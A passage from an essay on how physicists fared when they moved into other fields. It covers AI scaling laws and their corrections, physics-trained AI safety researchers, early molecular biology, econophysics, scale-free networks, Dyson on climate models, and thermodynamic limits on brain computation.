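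The approach resembled physics mainly in the details it ignored. The team found that the shape of a network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few per cent. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. They admitted that they had no theory to explain the formulas, and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath their "thermodynamics".

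Researchers who weren't physicists could also have done this. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported power laws relating error to the amount of training data, and Kaplan's team cites their work as some of the closest to its own. But Kaplan and colleagues covered model size, data and computing power together, over a much wider range, and turned the results into instructions for training models. A company could now train small models, fit a curve, and estimate the loss of a huge model before paying for it.

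### The mistake about data

The computing power needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the number of tokens it is trained on. A company with a fixed computing budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best size grows as the 0.73 power of the budget. By their estimate, a company with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Companies largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each parameter.

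Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for ten times the computing power. They fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

where *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the cost of having too few parameters and the cost of having too little data.

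DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens. By the team's fitted numbers, its limited number of parameters adds 0.05 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.22, so DeepMind had spent too much of its computing budget on parameters and too little on data. The team used the same budget to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the two amounts are 0.09 and 0.14, and the total is lower by about 0.05. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and was much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

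Later papers found problems with the correction, too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the team's reported margins of error, and refitted numbers roughly halve Chinchilla's predicted advantage. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a bias in one of the team's three methods, and estimate that it would waste about $1.4 million on a training run as large as that of Meta's Llama 3. These are refinements, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the basic advice still holds.

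### What had gone wrong?

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each step of training. Developers usually reduce it as training proceeds, and Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, however short. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and others in more than 900 runs. They began by imitating the original procedure, then changed one thing after another and recalculated the power of the budget at which the best model size grows:

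| Change to the procedure | Power of the budget |
|---|---|
| None (imitating the 2020 procedure) | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

The first figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for the amount of text processed at each step. The learning-rate schedule made little difference, and the final result matches Hoffmann's without it. The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually, mattered more. It was so long that small models needed extra data just to get through it. Large models didn't have this problem, so they seemed to need surprisingly little additional data.

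Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team had counted parameters. The team had left out the embeddings, the part of a network that turns each token into a list of numbers. Embeddings are a negligible part of a very large model but a big part of a tiny one. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from Hoffmann's formula and restricted it to the small model sizes in the 2020 paper, they got powers of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's figure.

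Porian and colleagues give less weight to counting, but both explanations involve the parts of the network that handle vocabulary, and small models whose results didn't carry over to large ones. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings because this gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". Models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single line. That helped to hide a mistake, though a physicist would naturally take it as a sign of having found the right variable.

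Kaplan said in 2025 that the trends are "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy". This is a large exaggeration. Physicists can predict the magnetism of an electron to about one part in a trillion, while the recommended exponent for model size fell from 0.73 to 0.5 in two years. The basic finding, that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale, has held up much better than the advice on model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as "a local empirical model", which seems about right. Part of the original mathematics may return, since *Skaling* (2026) combines the 2020 paper's way of linking size and data with Hoffmann's exponents and mostly gets a better fit than Hoffmann's formula.

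Companies no longer aim for Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter either. They often train well beyond it, because a smaller model trained on more text takes extra compute to train but less each time somebody uses it. The 2020 and 2022 formulas included only the compute used for training.

### Physicists in safety research

Other retrained physicists work on understanding AI systems or making them safe, where results are harder to measure than loss.

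Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, studies how AI might behave if it worked like a human brain. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything during a person's life, while the smaller part, which includes the brainstem, supplies inborn drives such as hunger. Programmers who built AI on this plan would have to write the drives, and nobody knows which drives would reliably make the AI care about people. Byrnes therefore tries to work out how the human brain produces compassion. He acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much the cortex learns from scratch. Today's LLMs are also built differently, so his work would be most valuable if a different kind of AI overtook them.

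Jesse Hoogland, who studied theoretical physics, leads Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to neural networks. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory. Ordinary statistics penalizes a model with *d* parameters and *n* pieces of data by about (*d*/2) ln *n* for its complexity. This penalty is too large for neural networks, because many different settings of their parameters do exactly the same thing. Watanabe replaced *d*/2 with a number λ that allows for this. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *a* × *b* and the right answer is always zero. The model is correct whenever either *a* or *b* is zero, and λ is ½, as for an ordinary model with one parameter, instead of 1.

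The theory predicts that learning can happen in jumps. A network settles on whichever solution has the lowest value of *nL* + λ ln *n*. If a complicated solution's loss is 0.01 lower than a simple one's but its λ is 5 higher, the network settles on the simple one until *n* reaches about 4,200, then switches to the complicated one. Physicists would call this a phase transition. Hoogland's group estimated λ during the training of a small language model and found distinct stages, in which the model first learned common pairs of tokens and later learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text. If this worked on large models, developers might see when a dangerous ability was forming. However, the theory describes an idealised kind of learning that differs from how developers train networks, and λ is difficult to estimate in a large one.

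### A fractal inside a network

The physicist Paul Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai founded Simplex, a research group that uses computational mechanics. Physicists developed this theory to study prediction in chaotic systems. It concerns an observer who sees a sequence of symbols and knows what kind of machine produces them, but can't see the machine's current state.

Suppose a machine repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees "01" can tell that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, and both are equally likely. Either observer should give the next digit even odds, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01" and has a 75% chance of being 1 following "10". To predict well beyond the next digit, an observer must therefore track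 a belief state, a set of probabilities for the machine's possible states.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, does this. They trained one to predict the output of a machine with three hidden states. A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle. According to the theory, a perfect observer's beliefs about this machine form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

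The network's internal activity at that stage consisted of 64 numbers. The researchers looked for weighted sums of those numbers that would give the correct belief for each input, and the fractal appeared when they plotted the results. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the sums to 20% of the inputs and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong input, the picture collapsed to a point, so the fractal wasn't just a product of the fitting method.

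A test with a second machine showed that the network represented more than its prediction of the next symbol. This machine had 36 possible belief states, many of which led to the same prediction. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched the differences between next-symbol predictions (0.31).

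This was an impressive success for the theory, which had predicted an unusual shape. But the network was tiny and had been trained only on the machine's output.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the leading AI conference NeurIPS, tested six ordinary LLMs on long sequences from 40 such machines. Nobody had trained the LLMs on these sequences, so they had to work out the pattern as they read. The researchers could recover the correct beliefs from the models' activity, with *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced a belief inside a model with an unrelated one, the model's predictions got much worse, which suggests that it was using the original belief. However, the researchers chose machines that the LLMs could already predict well, so the result doesn't show how common this is.

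The evidence for ordinary language is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on natural-looking text tracked an eight-state variable hidden in it, though less precisely than a perfect observer would. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports what it calls preliminary evidence from a Google model trained on normal text. The search found 13 candidate structures, but only a few passed a test of whether they helped prediction. Nobody has yet shown that the method can reveal something a developer would need to know for safety, such as whether a model believes what it is telling a user.

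### Counting only the successes

Physicists seem to be common in AI. An interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who has a physics background, includes a chapter called "Why are there so many physicists in AI?" (Amodei and Midha, 2023, in *Improving AI*). Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI* describes an influx of theoretical physicists into the leading laboratories and discusses whether they have special abilities or are following others into the field. Some fellowships encourage the move. One is PIBBSS, which brings people from other sciences into AI safety and was one of Shai's affiliations on the 2024 paper.

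There seems to be no reliable count of how many AI researchers trained in physics, and a list of famous ones can't replace it. If 1,000 physicists moved into AI and ten did outstanding work, their success rate was 1%, which is unremarkable if everyone else's was also 1%. People who finish a doctorate in theoretical physics were also unusually good at mathematics before they started, so they should be compared with equally able people from other fields.

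A fair list would also include physicists' ideas that AI developers didn't take up, such as causal entropic forces, which Wissner-Gross once called a grand unified theory of intelligence. Luck also matters. Kaplan says he was "very lucky to know the right people", including many of Anthropic's future founders, and an equally talented physicist without those friends might have stayed in physics.

### What did retraining change?

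The physicists' methods didn't change much when they moved into AI. Kaplan looked for large-scale trends and tried to make them precise, as he had in physics, and Riechers used a theory he already knew. Kaplan did his most important work in AI while he was still a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University. The first page of the 2020 paper lists him both there and at OpenAI.

OpenAI gave him access to evidence, because it had the computers to train models across a millionfold range of sizes and colleagues who knew how to do it. He could not have worked out the number 0.076 by reasoning about neural networks alone.

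Mistakes in his advice were also much more likely to be caught than a public physicist's usually are, because the advice contained numbers, rival companies were spending millions of dollars based on it, and anyone with enough computing power could check it. Mistakes in Byrnes's work would be less likely to be caught, because nobody has built the kind of AI he writes about.

In the talk where he described his scaling laws, Kaplan also said that scaling suggests a smooth curve towards human-level AI. He has relevant evidence on that question and a large financial stake in the answer. Training another 400 small models could show his scaling laws to be wrong, but it wouldn't settle whether scaling leads to human-level AI, because loss measures how well a model predicts text, and the 2020 paper left open how far a lower loss would translate into greater ability.

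## How did physicists fare when they entered other fields?

Physicists who entered other fields usually raised good questions, but their first answers were often wrong or overstated. Those who stayed and learned the new field's methods, as Max Delbrück did in biology, have the best record. However, some physicists who had learned very little still changed the fields they entered.

### A book about life

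Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, gave public lectures in Dublin in 1943 and published them the next year as *What Is Life?* He wanted to know how genes can be so reliable. Most laws of physics hold because huge numbers of atoms average out. If a result depends on *n* atoms, chance disturbs it by roughly one part in √*n*, which is 10% for 100 atoms but 0.1% for a million. Schrödinger thought a gene might consist of only about a thousand atoms, yet families pass on the same features for centuries.

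Erwin Schrödinger proposed that a gene is a molecule whose chemical bonds keep it stable, and that it carries a "code-script" for the organism. He also suspected that living things obey further laws of physics that nobody had yet discovered.

*An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* calls Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* a popularization, because Delbrück and two colleagues had already described the gene as a molecule in 1935. It also mentions a basic mistake that the biologist Sydney Brenner found in the book. Schrödinger wrote as though chromosomes contained both the plan of an organism and the machinery to carry it out, but they contain only the plan and a description of the machinery.

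Max Perutz, who won a Nobel prize for working out the structure of haemoglobin, was harsher about Schrödinger's book. In *Physics and the riddle of life* (1987), he concluded that the book's true claims weren't original and that most of its original ones were known to be false even in 1944. He thought ordinary chemistry, which Schrödinger had largely ignored, could explain how single molecules behave so reliably.

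The book still mattered because people read it. Francis Crick, James Watson and Maurice Wilkins, who shared the Nobel prize for the structure of DNA, all said it had influenced them. *Molecular Biology*, an essay on the field's origins, warns that people in the young field may have been claiming famous founders for it. The essay's list of people who acknowledged a debt to the book even includes Delbrück, who can hardly have taken up biology because of a book based on his own paper. According to *Biophysics*, many physicists were also tired of war work and looking for something new, so some would probably have left physics anyway. The historian Daniel Kevles reports that Perutz recalled that few of the recruits, who solved problems at the laboratory bench, cared much about Schrödinger's deep question.

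### Delbrück learns the experiments

Delbrück had trained as a theoretical physicist, and he too hoped that biology would reveal new physical laws. But in 1937 he moved to California, where he learned to experiment on phages, viruses that infect bacteria, from a scientist who was already growing them.

In 1943 the physicist Max Delbrück and the microbiologist Salvador Luria worked out how bacteria become resistant to a phage, a virus that infects them. If contact with the phage gives each bacterium a small chance of becoming resistant, similar cultures should have similar numbers of survivors. If resistance comes from random mutations before contact, a few cultures should have far more survivors than the rest, because a mutation early in a culture's growth leaves many resistant descendants. In one experiment with 20 cultures, the average was about 11 survivors, but 11 cultures had none and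 one had 107. If contact caused the resistance, the chance of a culture having no survivors, given that average, would be only about 1 in 85,000, so the mutations must have happened before contact.

Luria had the idea for the experiment, and Delbrück supplied much of the mathematics. Delbrück also persuaded other researchers to study the same few phages so that they could compare results, and from 1945 he ran a summer course that taught newcomers the methods. He and Luria shared a Nobel prize in 1969, though the new laws of physics he had gone into biology hoping to find never appeared.

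### Gamow's twenty holes

*The Roots of Bioinformatics* recounts that George Gamow, a physicist known for his work on the Big Bang, wrote to Watson and Crick soon after they published the structure of DNA in 1953. He wanted to know how a sequence of DNA's four kinds of base could specify a protein, which is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid.

He noticed diamond-shaped holes in the structure and suggested that each one held a particular amino acid. Four bases surround a hole. Two of them are partners across the double helix, where A always pairs with T and C with G, so that pair has two possibilities if its orientation is ignored. The other two can each be any of the four bases, which gives ten combinations if their order is ignored. Two times ten is 20, exactly the number of amino acids. The title of Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* describes the scheme fairly.

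In Gamow's code, three bases determine each amino acid, and neighbouring triplets share two bases. Crick soon found that this code couldn't produce the proteins biochemists had sequenced. But there were more ways to reassign the triplets to amino acids than any computer could check. Brenner found a way to rule out all such codes at once, which he explains in Web of Stories' *Overlapping triplet code*. If triplets overlap like this, four bases in a row determine two neighbouring amino acids. There are only 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 sequences of four bases, but 20<sup>2</sup> = 400 possible pairs of amino acids, so at least 144 pairs could never occur.

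In 1954 biochemists had sequenced so little protein that Brenner could show only that such a ban was unlikely. Three years later he published a proof in *On the Impossibility of All Overlapping Triplet Codes* (Brenner 1957). In an overlapping code, only four triplets can follow any given triplet, so an amino acid with 17 known successors would need at least five triplets. Brenner added up the minimum for all 20 amino acids and got more than the 64 triplets that exist.

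Gamow's question proved useful even though his answer was wrong. Crick says in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?* that he and Watson drew up the now standard list of 20 amino acids in response to Gamow's letter.

Crick then made a similar mistake, although he had left physics years earlier and knew far more biology than Gamow. In 1957 he and two colleagues proposed a code that a cell could read in only one way, wherever it started. This rules out AAA and the three other triplets that repeat one base. The remaining 60 fall into groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, and the code can use only one triplet from each group, which again gives 20. This code was also wrong. In 1961 experimenters found that the RNA triplet UUU, which Crick's scheme forbade, stands for an amino acid. The real code has six triplets for some amino acids and one for others.

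### How often do markets crash?

Econophysicists apply the methods of statistical physics to economies. Their best-known result concerns returns, the percentage changes in a price. Simple financial models assume that returns follow a bell curve. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of American shares, fell by 20%, when a typical daily move was about 1%. If returns followed a bell curve, a fall that large almost certainly wouldn't have happened even if markets had been open since the Big Bang.

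In the late 1990s the physicist Eugene Stanley and his colleagues analysed 40 million price changes from American markets. They found that the probability of a return larger than *x* falls roughly as 1/*x*<sup>3</sup>, so a move twice as large is about eight times rarer. If returns followed a bell curve, a move of ten standard deviations would be more than 10<sup>16</sup> times rarer than one of five. Researchers have found similar results in many other markets.

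Economists already knew that large price moves were too common to fit a bell curve. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had shown this for cotton prices in 1963, and the economist Thomas Lux had measured it for German shares in 1996. The physicists mainly added precision, because they had far more data.

Lux and three other economists published "Worrying trends in econophysics" in 2006. According to the abstract, which *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011) reprints, they complained that econophysicists didn't know the existing economics, resisted rigorous statistics, and expected to find universal laws everywhere. They worried most about the theoretical models. In a typical one, pairs of people meet at random, pool their money and divide it by chance, as colliding gas molecules share energy. The total amount of money never changes, and after many meetings people's holdings follow an exponential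 curve, with about 5% of people holding more than three times the average. But a modern economy also produces new income, which such a model leaves out.

That objection seems right to me, at least against anyone who offers such models as explanations of income, but it doesn't apply to the measurements of returns. Two of the critics, Steve Keen and Paul Ormerod, had written books attacking mainstream economics, so the group wasn't simply protecting its profession from outsiders.

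The physicist Joseph McCauley, in *Response to Worrying Trends in Econophysics*, agreed with much of the criticism but disputed part of the proposed remedy. *Why Money Trickles Up* replies more defiantly. It adapts a remark by the physicist Ernest Rutherford to say that anyone who needs statistics to prove a theory should have thought of a better one. This is poor advice for studying crashes, where the question is how often rare events happen.

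Some economists took up econophysics. Xavier Gabaix worked with Stanley's group on a theory of large returns and reviewed power laws for an economics journal in 2009. But a 2019 paper was titled "Econophysics: Still fringe after 30 years?"

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

The 1/*x*<sup>3</sup> rule for returns is a power law, and physicists had good reason to look for one. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) explains that power laws had helped them describe very different materials with the same mathematics.

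In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported a power law in the networks they examined, including one of web pages. The share of nodes with *k* links fell roughly as *k*<sup>−α</sup>, where α is a constant. Such a network has a few hubs with enormous numbers of links. Barabási and Albert called it scale-free and argued that the pattern was universal. They explained it by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Holme (2019) notes in *Rare and everywhere* that critics pointed out early on that others had already discovered both the pattern and the mechanism.

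Researchers usually looked for power laws by drawing a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount. If *p* = *Ck*<sup>−α</sup>, then log *p* = log *C* − α log *k*, which is a straight line. A power law must therefore look straight on such a plot, but so do many other curves over a limited range. (The scaling laws in AI research are straight lines on such plots too, but they relate two measured quantities instead of counting how common something is.)

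The most important alternative is the log-normal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of a quantity, which arises when many random factors multiply together. On a log-log plot it bends, sometimes very gently. If the natural logarithm of *k* has a standard deviation of 3, the slope changes by only about 0.26 each time *k* grows tenfold, which few people would notice by eye. The two curves differ most at the far right of the plot, where there may be only a few nodes.

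Drawing the best line through the points can also give the wrong exponent. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line through the usual histogram gave 1.5, while a better method, which finds the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave 2.49. They also devised a test that fits a power law to the data, measures the largest gap between the two, and generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law. If fewer than 10% of these show a larger gap, the test rejects the power law. Otherwise the power law is plausible, but researchers still have to compare it with rivals such as the log-normal. Mark Newman is a physicist, so some of the correction came from inside physics.

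### Are scale-free networks rare?

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied these methods to 928 sets of network data from biology, technology, social life and other areas. Only 4% met their strictest standard. This requires that, in nearly every version of the network, a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 is plausible and no alternative distribution fits clearly better. A power law was at least plausible in 29% of the data sets, and a log-normal distribution fitted as well or better in 88%. No social network met the standard for either of the two strictest categories. Fungal networks, which nobody would expect to be scale-free, made up 28% of the collection, but leaving them out raised the share meeting the strictest standard only to 5%.

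Barabási replied to an earlier version of the paper in an essay called "Love is All You Need". He argued that real networks also lose nodes and gain links between existing ones, and that network theory predicts how these processes distort the power law. He compared fitting a pure power law to such networks to dropping a feather, seeing it drift, and concluding that Newton was wrong about gravity. He also found a weakness in the test. By the paper's own figures, 38% of artificial networks grown by preferential attachment failed the lowest standard for a plausible power law and none reached the highest, while 51% of purely random networks passed the lowest.

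Part of the trouble was that the method splits a directed network into three lists of degrees (links in, links out and both), and a power law may hold for only one of them. In the published paper, Broido and Clauset therefore tried a more lenient version that required only one list to pass. The artificial networks then reached the top category, but only 18% of the real ones did.

van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, make a subtler objection. In the original preferential attachment model, the share of nodes with degree *k* is 4/[*k*(*k*+1)(*k*+2)]. This approaches a power law with exponent 3 as *k* grows, but it falls by a factor of 4 between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, where a pure law would fall by 8. In their simulations the test worked properly only above about 10,000 nodes, and some 70% of Broido and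 Clauset's networks were smaller than that. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 4%. But if small networks can't disprove the scale-free claim, they can't have supported it either.

Measurement is still a problem. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) fitted 3,440 lists of degrees from the same collection in two standard ways. In 10.6% of cases, the two fits disagreed on whether the variation in degree stays finite as a network grows. Some famous predictions depend on whether it does, including the claim that even a weakly infectious disease can spread through a large scale-free network.

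The feather comparison would be more convincing if Barabási had predicted each network's bend in advance, as a physicist can predict the effect of air resistance. If any bend counts as a correction, hardly any network with hubs could count against the theory. The claim that one power law describes most real networks has not held up well, but the claim that many networks have far more hubs than chance would produce has, and it is enough for many practical purposes. Holme (2018), in *me and power laws*, concedes that he and others used crude methods to claim exact laws.

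### Dyson and the climate models

Freeman Dyson, a theorist famous for his work on quantum electrodynamics, told climate scientists that they were wrong. In a 2007 essay, "Heretical Thoughts about Science and Society", he wrote that climate models describe the motion of air and oceans well but describe clouds, dust, chemistry and living things badly. He called the alarm about global warming grossly exaggerated.

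Dyson had some experience in climate research. He had worked on carbon dioxide with specialists in Tennessee in the 1970s and published a plan to absorb it by planting trees. Climate scientists also agreed that clouds were a weak point in the models. But uncertainty about clouds means that warming could be either worse or milder than the models predict, so it doesn't support his conclusion.

Dyson's criticism of the models could also be tested. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They found that 14 matched the warming that followed, once they adjusted for the actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. The models could predict average warming even though they represented clouds poorly. Dyson, who died in 2020, never accepted the mainstream view. In 2009 he had told an interviewer that he didn't know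 much about the technical facts and objected mainly to how climate scientists treated their critics.

### What did the successful ones have in common?

| Who | Time spent learning the field | Work with specialists | Contact with data | Response to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger | Little | Little | Second-hand | Made minor changes |
| Delbrück | Decades | Close | Did experiments | Welcomed it |
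| Gamow | Little at first | Frequent letters and meetings | A few protein sequences | Dropped the code and tried others |
| Econophysicists | Varied | Some, more later | Very large data sets | Divided |
| Network physicists | Varied | Some | Many networks, weak tests at first | Divided |
| Dyson | Some years in the 1970s | Early on | Little later on | Didn't change his mind |

Delbrück does well on all four features and has the most solid achievements. Time spent in the field doesn't fully explain why some physicists did better than others. Dyson had spent longer on climate than Gamow had on proteins when Gamow proposed his code, yet Gamow did better, mainly because his code was exact enough for Brenner to refute and he then gave it up.

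Having plenty of data did not always help physicists test their ideas. Barabási and Albert had a lot of it, but they used log-log plots, which rarely show that a power law is wrong. Delbrück and Luria had only 20 small cultures in the experiment described above, but those were enough to decide between two explanations.

The table also doesn't show that success can be judged in different ways. Schrödinger failed by Perutz's standard, since he said little that was both new and true. But he may have done more for biology than most biologists by drawing others into the field. *The power of theory in the life sciences*, published in 2026, stresses that he offered no new data yet had a profound effect on later experiments.

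These cases can't establish a rule about when physicists succeed. Even if each feature is treated as either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and six cases cover at most six. The features also tend to occur together, because someone who spends years in a field will meet its specialists and handle its data. All six cases are famous, which makes them as unrepresentative as a list of well-known physicists in AI.

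Delbrück's career alone refutes the claim that physicists can't master biology, and Crick's code shows that someone who has mastered it can still be misled by neat arithmetic. Finding out how often either happens would require a list of physicists who changed fields, drawn up before anyone knew how they had done.

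## Which skills from physics help in judging AI?

Physics training helps most with checking numbers and working out what is possible. It helps somewhat with forecasting and judging the risk of disaster, but very little with predicting how companies will behave or understanding what consciousness is. Skills seldom seem to carry over between fields that have little in common, so a physicist who can estimate the power of a star won't necessarily be good at estimating what a government will do.

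### How much can 20 watts compute?

Order-of-magnitude estimation means working out a quantity to within about a factor of ten from a few rough facts. It is most useful for claims about present systems. For example, a line of arithmetic comparing the size of Llama 2 with the size of its training text shows that the model can't have stored all of the text.

Knowledge of physical limits helps in judging whether machines could surpass people. Hawking and Tegmark both said that the laws of physics allow it. One way to check is to compare the brain with the best that physics permits.

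In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. The reasoning comes from statistical mechanics. A memory cell that may hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, but once someone resets it to 0 it has only one, so its entropy has fallen by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature *T*, this means the cell must give off heat of at least

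*E* = *kT* ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 310 × 0.693 joules, or about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

Estimates of what the brain actually does are far lower. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mainly counts signals crossing the connections between neurons and allows 1 to 100 arithmetical operations for each. He considers it plausible that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second would be enough to match the brain, and more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be.

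The table compares these figures with NVIDIA's specifications for its Blackwell Ultra chip. The last row uses an estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, of the highest energy efficiency that conventional silicon chips could reach. They added up the energy lost to switching transistors, charging wires and leakage, and hoped to be right to within a factor of ten.

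| | Operations per second | Power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10<sup>13</sup> | 20 W | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10<sup>15</sup> | 20 W | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Brain, high estimate | 10<sup>17</sup> | 20 W | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1,400 W | 1 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Best possible silicon chip | 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 20 W | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

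On the middle estimate, the brain uses about seven million times as much energy per operation as Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. An operation usually erases several bits, but that still leaves a lot of room for greater efficiency. The best silicon chip would do some 90 times as much as the brain on the same power. If the high estimate is right, the chip would only about match the brain, but a machine can use more than the brain's 20 watts. NVIDIA says that 100 megawatts can supply 40,000 of its newest chips, and the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives their peak speed as 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second each. Together they could do as many operations as two million brains, on the middle estimate.

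Physics therefore doesn't limit intelligence to what the human brain can achieve. This supports Hawking's premise much better than his earthworm example did, but Carlsmith assumes that a powerful enough computer could do anything a brain does, which Penrose denies.

The calculation doesn't show whether or when machines will surpass people. If operations per second were enough, a data centre like the one just described could already do the work of two million people. Someone still has to create the right software, and Carlsmith warns that this may be very hard. A machine's energy use also doesn't indicate what it would try to do, so the calculation has no bearing on how dangerous the machine would be.

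Even the figure of 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> isn't a strict cap on how much a brain can compute. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computation that keeps enough information to run backwards erases nothing. Carlsmith asked several physicists whether this loophole matters in practice. One of them, Kaplan, expected roughly one erasure per operation because people seldom do anything complicated with a bit before discarding it. His answer is an informed judgment about how computers usually work, so it supports the figure much less firmly than a law of physics would.

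People who know the physics also disagree about how efficient the brain is. In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that it is already close to the practical limits, while *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that his analysis is wrong. The answer matters less to AI than one might expect. Cannell himself thinks that about 1,000 chips could already run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, using a kilowatt each, if we knew the algorithms. A kilowatt is 50 times the power a brain uses, but the electricity costs far less than a salary.

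### Choosing which line to extend

Physicists get a lot of practice at fitting and extrapolating trends, which helps with forecasts. Kaplan, for example, asked whether AI's errors followed a power law. Physicists also know that growth can run into a limit. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* says that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would go from Blackwell Ultra's efficiency to Ho and colleagues' limit in about 18 years.

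But the result depends heavily on which years are used to fit the trend. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) used a doubling time of 1.57 years for the efficiency of computers from 1946 to 2009, and expected the trend to reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, the doubling time after 2000 was already longer, at 2.7 years. Over 30 years, the two rates lead to efficiencies that differ by a factor of about 250.

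Extrapolation also depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. A physicist who had fitted a curve perfectly to arithmetic capacity would have missed much of the change. And as Kaku's rust belt warning showed, one can know where a trend must end without knowing how an industry will respond.

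Statistical mechanics is useful for judging a narrower set of claims, about how present systems behave as a whole. It describes what large numbers of simple parts do on average, and physicists have used it to calculate how many memories a Hopfield network can hold. An LLM's average prediction error is a similar quantity. But most safety worries concern rare events, such as the one conversation in a million in which a model helps somebody make a weapon, and a good theory of the average may not help with those.

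### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists have unusual practice at judging unlikely catastrophes, because people have feared that their experiments would cause one. The 1940s worry about igniting the atmosphere was an early case. A better-documented one began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together.

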